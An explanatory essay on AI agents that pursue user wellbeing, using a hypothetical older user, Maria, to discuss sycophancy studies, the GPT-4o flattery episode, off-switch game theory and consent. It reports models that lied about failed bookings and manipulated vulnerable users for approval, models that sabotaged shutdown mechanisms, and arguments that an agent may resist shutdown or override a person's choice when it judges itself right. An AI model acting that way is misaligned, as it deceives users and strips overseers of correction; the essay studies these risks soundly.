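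Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, playing down the risks of smoking and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, it sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. An agent trained this way might tell Maria on Sunday that a visitor was coming on Tuesday, even though the volunteer service's website was down, and get a thumbs-up from her two days before she found out that no one was coming.

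Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that most users gave sensible feedback and only a small share rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify those users from their background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint. If an agent treated 1,000 older residents this way, about 20 would get harmful advice, and the average rating would still look excellent.

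The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into every round, up to 75% of the data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on standard tests. They also had another model screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings but began steering people away from making them, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% manipulable users.

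When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the result means that if an agent says it booked a visitor for Maria's own good, its explanation is weak evidence that her good was a reason for the booking.

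No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. They also call the smoking setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same kinds of behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

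A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*.

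OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and to how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

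OpenAI's automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were favourable. By Sunday, two days after the release, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

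The episode doesn't show how much harm thumbs-up data does, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is more useful as a lesson in how to check a proxy. The model's fault was that it had become too good at being liked, so a trial that measured whether users liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem. An agent's makers would make the same mistake if they tested a mood-raising agent on Maria by looking at her mood readings.

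User feedback did help after the release, when OpenAI monitored it along with early usage and internal signals. A signal can help detect problems even if it is a poor one to maximise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Trials of flattering assistants

Randomised experiments have tested whether flattery does more than make conversations pleasanter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on conflicts such as a quarrel with a friend. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma where most outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that either took their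 side or didn't.

People rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. They also became more certain that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. Their willingness to put things right fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. The smallest figures come from the most realistic experiment, and even those describe intentions after one conversation. The experiments compared the flattering assistant with one that disapproved of what the person had done, not with a neutral one, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval.

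Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, on topics chosen so that agreeing with the user could do harm. People felt better after talking to the flattering assistant and felt that it understood them. After three weeks, those who had the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they spent no less time with others and their general emotional wellbeing was no different.

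The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory. Their analysis suggests an explanation. People felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, but the margin was 0.56 points with the neutral assistant and only 0.13 with the flattering one. If Maria's agent always agreed with her, she might come to find talking to her sister hard work.

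Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering assistant. They mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. On a simple desire theory of wellbeing, these people got what they wanted. But they chose after three exchanges with each assistant, without knowing the later effects, so an informed-desire theorist would give the choice less weight.

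Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied friendliness, as distinct from flattery, with 2,028 British adults over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm, with simulated emotions and signs of wanting a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday. They rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People with warmer versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in having an AI companion in future.

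The warmer versions also put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this effect faded over the weeks. A month with a warm version made no detectable difference on established questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. A hedonist would count the good moods as real but small gains. A company that trained on first impressions would have concluded that warmth did people a lot of good.

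### Ratings that held up

People's ratings of how helpful each conversation was did better as a signal in the four-week trial. On average, people rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful, and this comparison did not clearly change over the month. The questionnaires showed no difference between the versions either.

The same trial also assigned people to talk about either personal matters or politics. Compared with those who discussed politics, people who discussed personal matters rated the model slightly more likeable but 4 points less helpful, and ended the month with marginally worse emotional health. In both comparisons, the helpfulness ratings agreed with the health questionnaires, while the likeability ratings didn't. Two comparisons with small effects are weak evidence, but they suggest that asking people whether something was useful can reveal more about their welfare than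 asking whether they enjoyed it.

Flattery seems to make helpfulness ratings unreliable too. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues found the flattering assistant more helpful as well as more pleasant, and those in the study by Cheng and colleagues judged its answers to be better and often described it as objective or fair. This may be because people can tell warmth apart from useful advice, but an answer that agrees with them looks correct. A helpfulness rating may therefore be safe to use when an agent is choosing a tone of voice, but not when it is deciding whether to tell Maria that she was rude to her neighbour.

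### A good answer and a good life

Feedback on chat answers is very different from a measure of wellbeing. A person gives a thumbs-up to one answer within moments, usually without knowing what the advice will lead to, while welfare also depends on what happens after the conversation. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what training does with a signal than about what would happen with a carefully built measure of flourishing, like the one Ruan and colleagues propose. Such a measure would still have errors for an agent to find, but fewer of them would come from judging an answer too early.

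Wellbeing changes slowly, as van der Maden and colleagues pointed out, so trials of three or four weeks may also be too short to detect a benefit or a harm. The questionnaires do show that people can have pleasant conversations without having a noticeably better month.

Maria's device is a closer measure of wellbeing than a thumbs-up, since it tracks her mood all day without her having to press anything. It would be a better guide if the agent only observed her. But an agent rewarded for raising the reading has many more ways to do so than a chatbot has to earn a thumbs-up. The chatbot can change only what it says, while the agent also controls Maria's calendar and could cancel anything that makes her frown, such as physiotherapy.

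## If an agent knew what was good for people, would it still have reason to ask?

Suppose engineers solved the problems with smiles and thumbs-up ratings, so that Maria's agent estimated how good a visitor would be for her rather than how happy she would look. The agent would still have to choose between booking a visitor and asking her. The best-known model of this choice comes from work on whether a machine would let people switch it off.

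### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once someone has turned it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Such a machine has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no wish to survive for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design without this incentive. Their game is a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human. She knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first, and it can

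- act at once, bypassing her;
- propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off; or
- switch itself off.

For Maria, switching the agent off can mean just refusing one of its plans. If the agent books a visitor without telling her, it bypasses her.

| Agent's move | Maria would say yes | Maria would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
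| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of proposing and waiting minus the value of the best move the agent could make alone. In the original visitor example, with a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20, booking was worth 1 and doing nothing 0. Asking carries no penalty in this game, so letting Maria decide is worth 7, and the incentive is 7 − 1 = 6.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the same answer for anyone who always chooses what is better for her:

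Δ = min(*P*(*U* > 0) × average gain, *P*(*U* < 0) × average loss) = min(7, 6) = 6.

Letting Maria decide is worth 7 more than doing nothing, because the good visits still happen, and 6 more than booking, because the bad visits don't. Booking is the agent's best alternative, so Δ is 6. By the theorem, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure therefore gains a little by asking. This gain is again the value of information, which here comes from Maria's decision.

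Proposing a visit can be better than booking it only if her decision depends on what is good for her. If she decided by tossing a coin, proposing the visit would be worth 0.5, which is less than booking it. The robot treats a person switching it off differently from a power cut because the person probably has a reason.

The incentive also shrinks as the agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out its size for a robot whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

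Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *P*(correction).

Here *r* is the average rate at which the person's chance of saying yes rises with *U*, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. If the agent expects a visit to be worth 5 and Maria never errs, Δ is about 2.0 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.4 when it is 5, and 0.004 when it is 2. When Δ is that small, almost any drawback can make asking the worse choice.

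### Doubting her judgement

People make mistakes about what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't tell whether something is wrong with the driving. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave the person a fixed chance of choosing wrongly. Asking is then worth

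*P*(good) × *P*(she is right) × gain − *P*(bad) × *P*(she is wrong) × loss,

because a good visit happens only if Maria correctly accepts it, and a bad one only if she mistakenly does.

Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that a visitor would do her good, and she answers wrongly one time in five. Booking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Asking is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the agent stops asking. Asking is worth less because her mistaken refusals would lose 1.9 points on average, while her correct refusals would save only 0.8.

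| Agent's confidence that a visit is good | Book | Ask, if Maria never errs | Ask, if she errs one time in five | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% |

The surer the agent is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate from Maria. In the last row it already knows what is best, so following her answer can't improve its choice and could make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain about *U* only if the person never errs, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that if messages reduce the payoff even slightly, a certain robot never defers, even to a person who always chooses well.

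Even a small chance that a person's answer will mislead an agent can be enough reason not to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking a truthful Alice is worth 40.5. But her answer might mislead Rob because the phone line is bad, or because she is lying to Rob or to herself. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. However small the chance, as long as it is above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob doesn't defer, by making Rob more confident that Alice would want the hotel.

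Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from their answers. Rob always has a reason to hear Alice's answer if it may then do as it likes, because an agent that reasons in the standard way never expects free information to leave it worse off. In Maria's case, the 95% agent could ask, hear "no" and still calculate an 83% chance that a visit would do her good, since most of her refusals in this example are mistakes about good visits. Booking against her wishes would be worth 4.8, so the agent would book. A user who saw only that the agent always asked would think it was deferring.

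This is a serious problem for a built-in welfare objective whose makers treat it as complete. An agent with such an objective doesn't consider that the objective might be wrong, so it can explain a disagreement with Maria only by supposing that she is mistaken. This would make the agent hardest to correct when its objective was wrong. An agent that had matched "happy" with "smiling", for example, would see her complaint about the visitors as poor judgement.

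Designers can give an agent reason to ask by making it uncertain about its objective. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports asks more and achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They recommend that its uncertainty match the evidence. Current methods may not achieve this. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each revealed 30 slightly unreliable preferences to a robot. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred to the person, while a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never did.

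Whether the robot's beliefs match the evidence also depends on its initial beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. Neth points out that they must now specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Whether Rob's refusal to ask looks sensible or alarming depends on how reasonable its beliefs are.

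Neth also doubts that every agent will want to learn. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome can reasonably turn down free information, because the information might mislead it. Updating beliefs perfectly is computationally intractable, and an agent that knows it may update badly can have a reason to avoid new information. These cases seem less pressing than the possibility that an agent is confident in itself and doubts other people, which requires no unusual theory of choice.

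### Facts that only she knows

An agent could know what Maria wants from life without knowing everything that bears on a particular visit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still do something she knew to be disastrous, because she had key information that it lacked. Maria's agent might know precisely how much she values company and family peace, but not know that Tuesday's volunteer is her sister's ex-husband.

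The agent can have this reason to ask even when it is certain about her preferences. Suppose it is sure that ordinary visits are worth 10 to her, but allows an 8% chance that she knows something that would make this one worth −20. Booking is then worth 7.6, while asking is worth 9.2 if she reliably mentions any such problem. This reason applies only if the agent suspects that it is missing something.

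The agent may also know things that Maria doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where either side may have private information and the person always makes the best choice given what she knows. If one side knows everything the other knows, one best plan is to let that side decide. When each knows something the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive.

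In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the code for the job is in the old or the new style. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running it would be worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2. The pair then average 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the user can infer from the question that the code is new. She then agrees only on version 2.0, and the pair average 1.75. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with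 Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a similar case, in which an agent that asks in every situation lowers the joint payoff because the person can no longer tell which situation she is in.

Garber and colleagues then gave the user more information. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit does best with an assistant that always asks, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 1⅓. In this case, informing the user benefits her but makes the assistant defer to her less.

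When the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it leaves the decision to the person. Maria's agent should therefore tell her that her mood readings have been falling and who the volunteer is, and not just ask for a yes or a no. But allowing only a little more communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues built cases in which one extra message changed it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. They also found that extra information can lower the payoff when the person doesn't infer anything from the fact that the assistant is asking. The assistant could then have a reason to keep her less informed, and its objective in these games covers only the result, so it includes no penalty for doing that.

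### Choices she can't rank

Maria might see company and privacy as goods that she can't weigh against each other. She would then accept a visitor on Monday and refuse one on Thursday, though nothing had changed. An agent that assumes she has one fixed ranking would conclude that she often makes mistakes. By the figures above, it would then have less reason to consult her.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a machine, because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. Reward models are trained on comparisons with this flaw, since annotators must pick one of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

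They propose letting people give that reply and having the robot learn several scales of value instead of one. On a scale for companionship, a week with visitors might score 8 for Maria and a week without them 4. On a scale for privacy, the scores might be 3 and 9. Neither week scores higher on both scales, so the robot can't identify a best choice for her. In their earlier paper, Benavoli and colleagues expected that a robot that had to estimate several scales would be more uncertain and so would defer more often.

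If Maria can't rank two options, she still has to live with one of them. An agent can't discover which one she wants, because she doesn't yet prefer either. It can only leave the choice to her, so it has a reason to ask that better prediction wouldn't remove.

### When the agent has learned all it can

Most of an agent's remaining uncertainty about people can be reduced, and Yudkowsky's best-known objection to relying on that uncertainty starts from this point. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the argument with an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the one people intend. The AI starts pursuing the first goal and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first goal was wrong, so each of the other two now has a 50% chance of being right.

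Suppose an AI has two possible goals left and doesn't know which is right. Pursuing the right goal would be worth 100 if the AI knew which it was. A compromise between the two is worth 40, and people would achieve 60 by themselves if the AI shut down. If it can only compromise or shut down, it will shut down willingly. Although people are worse than the AI at achieving things, they know what to aim for.

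But the AI could instead avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a value of 100. The uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer gives it a reason to stay on and learn. It can resist even before it has finished learning if it foresees where that learning will lead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap in their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

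Maria's agent could take a cancelled visit as a sign that company isn't what she needs and let her plan the week herself. Or it could leave the next booking in place, watch her for a month, and then plan her weeks better than she would.

Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't learn which goal is right by watching people. This fails because the AI defers to people only if it thinks their behaviour reflects the right goal, in which case it can learn the goal from that behaviour. If no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, the AI would average over the possible goals and act as though it had one fixed goal.

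Some researchers think the objection is weaker than it seems, because an AI that had correctly learned what people value would be right if it concluded that shutting down would be bad for them. On this view, the danger comes from a starting list of possible goals that leaves out the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI might consult people carefully, but only about the colour.

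This reply only shifts the problem to the starting list, because nobody knows how to write one that is certain to include the truth. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* isn't persuaded by Yudkowsky's objection, but still accepts that uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only while there is something left to learn. An agent in Maria's home may have more to learn for a long time, because her health, friends and tastes will keep changing and new people will visit. Still, it will learn some things about her so well that her answer almost never surprises it. If information is the only reason to ask, it will stop asking about those things, which is fine for small matters such as which soup she wants.

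### Permission

Maria may mind if the agent doesn't ask her about who comes into her flat. Groll's example of two hospital patients showed how someone's decision can settle a matter without being evidence about what is good for her. If Maria has that kind of authority over who comes in, the agent needs her permission even when it knows what she will say.

People oppose paternalism for several reasons, some of which have less force against a well-informed agent. One is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than she does. That is a good reason to distrust officials and interfering relatives, but it doesn't apply if the agent knows better.

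Another possible reason to ask is that choosing is itself good for people. A designer can include this in the calculation. If having the choice were worth 2 points to Maria, asking would be worth 9.4 in the example where she errs one time in five, and booking would still be worth 8.5. But if the gains and losses were ten times as large, booking would be worth 85 and asking 76, so the agent would go back to booking without asking. A large enough benefit can outweigh the value of choosing, so Maria would have less control over more important decisions.

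Even if an agent knew that a visit would be good for Maria, she could still object to its booking without asking, because the decision is hers. The off-switch game leaves this objection out. Its payoff for booking without asking is *U* whether Maria would have said yes or no, so nothing counts against overriding her except any harm the visit does. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) criticises the general practice of representing a person's wellbeing with a single utility function. This practice implies that every part of a life fits on one scale, and that trading any part for any other is unobjectionable. Some followers of Immanuel Kant reject this because they think respect for people rules out trading away certain of their interests.

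London and Heidari offer a different account of help, based on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. They describe a person by her resources, her ability to use them, and the ways of living these make possible. A house with stairs, for example, is safe shelter only for someone strong enough to climb them. A system assists a person if it helps her advance her own plans while respecting her basic rights. A volunteer service that Maria can call on gives her more ways to live. A volunteer who turns up without being asked may fill a gap in her social life without advancing any plan she has. London and Heidari count help that fails in this way as a form of unjustified paternalism.

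If the agent's figures are right, Maria ends up 1.1 points worse off on average each time it leaves the decision to her (7.4 instead of 8.5). Anyone who defends her right to decide has to accept that she will sometimes be worse off as a result. Most people accept this in dealing with each other, as when they let a friend turn down a good job.

The authority has limits. The toddler should not direct the car, and an agent that finds Maria unconscious should call an ambulance without waiting for her consent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their argument about the toddler would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning is unaffected. In their model, though, the only difference between the toddler and the adult is how often each would choose badly. An agent that used Maria's age to estimate how often she would choose badly could treat her as the car treats the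 toddler, even though she manages her own affairs.

An agent doesn't need to ask permission every time, because people can consent to guidance in advance. Laukkonen and colleagues would let some people choose an assistant that just follows instructions and others choose one that holds them to their long-term goals. Maria could tell the agent to book a visitor whenever she has had three quiet days in a row. Her consent would then cover visits she hadn't specifically discussed, but probably not one from her former brother-in-law.

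### Writing consent into the objective

Defenders of built-in objectives can reply that if it matters that people decide for themselves, designers can include that in what the agent pursues. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that benevolence isn't enough to make an agent safe, because a benevolent agent that regards a human veto as mere interference still has a reason to weaken it. As one remedy, it similarly recommends making the person's say a valued part of the agent's goal instead of an outside constraint.

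The simplest way for designers to do this is to penalize the agent for acting without consent. In the running example, any penalty above 1.1 points would make the agent ask, but a fixed penalty fails once the stakes grow large enough, as with Balogh's simulated child.

Rewarding the agent when Maria says yes would be worse. It could ask when she is tired, overpraise the visitor, or repeat the question until she gives in. Benavoli and colleagues describe a related result about off switches, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved. An agent that prefers its off switch to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get them to press it. An agent that cares which answer Maria gives has the same kind of reason to influence her.

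Benavoli and colleagues propose a preference structure for off switches that avoids both problems. The robot prefers to stop if the person tells it to stop, and to carry on if she doesn't. It compares its options first by whether they respect her instruction and considers everything else only to break ties, so no amount of benefit can make up for disobeying.

In Maria's case, once she has refused, the agent ranks not booking above booking, whether the visit is worth 10 points or 10,000. Its opinion of her judgement no longer affects the result either, so it keeps deferring to her even if it doubts her judgement. It behaves as though the decision is hers, which is what Groll's account requires of a doctor facing a competent patient, although Groll would also care about the doctor's reasons.

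Suppose the agent gives her consent strict priority over her benefit. If it ranks its options by the probability that it has her consent, even a 0.01% doubt about whether she meant yes outweighs the whole benefit of the visit, and it will keep asking her to confirm. The priority therefore has to apply to what she actually said. Benavoli and colleagues also warn that a strict priority is simple to state but hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's choices.

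Telling a language model to allow shutdown doesn't reliably work. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers warned models that starting their next task would shut them down. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most of the models resisted more often when they were told to allow shutdown in the operator's standing instructions, which normally take precedence, than when they were told in the user's message.

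Training may do better than instructions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. Its reason to ask comes from those rewards, not from uncertainty about what people want, so it would still have reason to ask after learning Maria's preferences. But the rewards would have to be right, a difficulty that any built-in objective faces.

*The Veto Variable* also observes that fixing what agents want was never how people solved the problem of having agents act for others. Maria doesn't rely on her plumber's respect for her consent, because she can refuse to open the door. The volunteer service could give her similar protection by accepting bookings only from her, whatever her agent's objective is.

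## Are people's answers a better guide to their wellbeing than the signs?

In the calculations about deference, Maria had a fixed chance of answering wrongly, such as one in five. In practice, her agent affects that chance by choosing when to ask and how to word the question, and over months it may change what she wants. An agent rewarded for her approval might go wrong by producing approval, just as one rewarded for smiles can go wrong by producing smiles.

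### Changing the person who answers

In 2011, Yudkowsky considered having a machine with a badly written objective compare that objective with what its programmers say they meant. He liked this safeguard but doubted that it would be enough, because a machine that maximised the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. For example, if the programmers disagreed about some details, an honest correction might satisfy at most 95% of them, while rewiring would satisfy them all.

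The argument also bears on Hibbard's 2004 proposal, in which a machine learns what happiness is by seeking people's agreement. If Hibbard was right that such a machine would learn to classify things as people do, it wouldn't mistake tiny chirping speakers for people who agree with it. But programmers it had rewired to agree would still be people, and their agreement would be sincere, so the machine would change its own target by changing their minds.

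An agent could do something similar without touching anyone's brain. If Maria's approval is its reward, it might discourage her from ringing her sister, who thinks the agent is a nuisance.

### Why not ask before rewiring anyone?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked scenarios of this kind. The nanny is a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it thinks benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently reject. In the case of the rewired programmers, he asked why a machine that is supposed to check with them before it acts would rewire their brains before asking. He took Yudkowsky's answer to be that rewiring is more efficient, and he didn't see why efficiency would excuse a machine from its constraints.

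Loosemore then imagined the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, and that the drip is a perfect example. The scenario works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows it never lets later evidence count against its conclusions. But an intelligent machine would know that it is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn what it knows, and its probabilities contain errors. Its makers may still be revising its methods of reasoning, and limited computing power forces it to cut searches short, so its conclusions may depend on where it stopped. Loosemore argued that a machine that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as final would contradict itself.

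He thought his opponents had in mind a design he called "Canonical Logical AI", which stores its goals as explicit statements, gives every state of the world a score and maximises the expected score. His alternative was a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its motives would also be spread through the system, so one badly written goal could not take over. He noted that nobody had built a logical machine with general intelligence, while the roughly seven billion people alive were already swarm intelligences. He predicted that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible.

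Yudkowsky and Loosemore describe different agents. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent maximises the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring them is one way to raise it. Loosemore's machine must check with people before every action, so it would have to ask before rewiring anyone. His question is a good objection to the view that all safeguards must fail like the one in Yudkowsky's example. Still, an agent that always asks first could request permission to release microscopic robots for medical use, receive a sincere yes, and then use them to rewire the programmers. Checking protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to.

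The argument about infallibility is weaker, because the nanny could be right about everything it has worked out. If its objective counts only pleasure, the drip may well be the best plan. The programmers' protest then shows that they wrote the wrong objective, not that the nanny reasoned badly. A machine that doubts its own reasoning has cause to check it, but not to change its aim. The prediction that the nanny would rebuild itself is also hard to reconcile with Hibbard's proof that an agent of a similar kind won't choose to alter its own utility function. Loosemore's argument works for an agent whose objective is whatever the programmers intended, as in an assistance game, because their protest is then direct evidence that it has misunderstood its aim.

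Today's language models look more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine, since no line of code specifies their goals. Even so, the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to manipulate users.

### Approval from misled people

Evidence from real users suggests that people often approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

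The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got thumbs-ups more often than average. Where something had visibly gone wrong, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, to a former partner for example, often regretted it immediately, and these conversations got unusually low ratings. People who had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, gave higher ratings than average, and most went on believing it.

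People's approval seems to be a fair guide when they can notice an agent's mistakes. Maria could tell her agent that a note it wrote to her neighbour didn't sound like her. But if it gave her a wrong idea of why the neighbour stopped calling, she might not notice, and might well thank it for explaining.

These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. Picking the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 didn't change the share of risky answers much, so the model neither rewarded them as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest nor did much to reduce them.

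### Mistaken forecasts

Maria can misjudge how a visit will make her feel without anyone having manipulated her. Psychologists call predictions about one's own future feelings *affective forecasts*. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, reports that people are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

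| What people predicted | Scale | Prediction | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people: their mood if they were on dialysis | −2 to +2 | −0.4 | 0.7 (dialysis patients) |
| Dialysis patients: their mood if they were healthy | −2 to +2 | 1.2 | 0.8 (healthy people) |
| Healthy people: happiness with a chronic illness | 1 to 9 | 3.9 | 5.9 (ill people) |
| Kidney patients: gain in quality of life a year after a transplant | 0 to 100 | 25 | 15 |
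| Californians' lead over Midwesterners in life satisfaction | −5 to +5 | 0.6 | About 0 |

The review gives two main explanations. People imagining an event think about little else, so they overlook the meals, friends and television that will still occupy them. They also underestimate how well they will adapt. The size of the error is uncertain, partly because someone who has been ill for years may use a happiness scale differently from someone who hasn't.

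Researchers also disagree about how much error these forecasts contain. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that much of it came from the way researchers asked their questions. People predicted how an event would make them feel, but researchers later asked how they felt in general. When the later question was about the event itself, the forecasts looked much better. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine's group tried the changes its critics wanted and found the same pattern. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses concentrated on inaccuracy, so researchers may have paid too little attention to the forecasts people get right.

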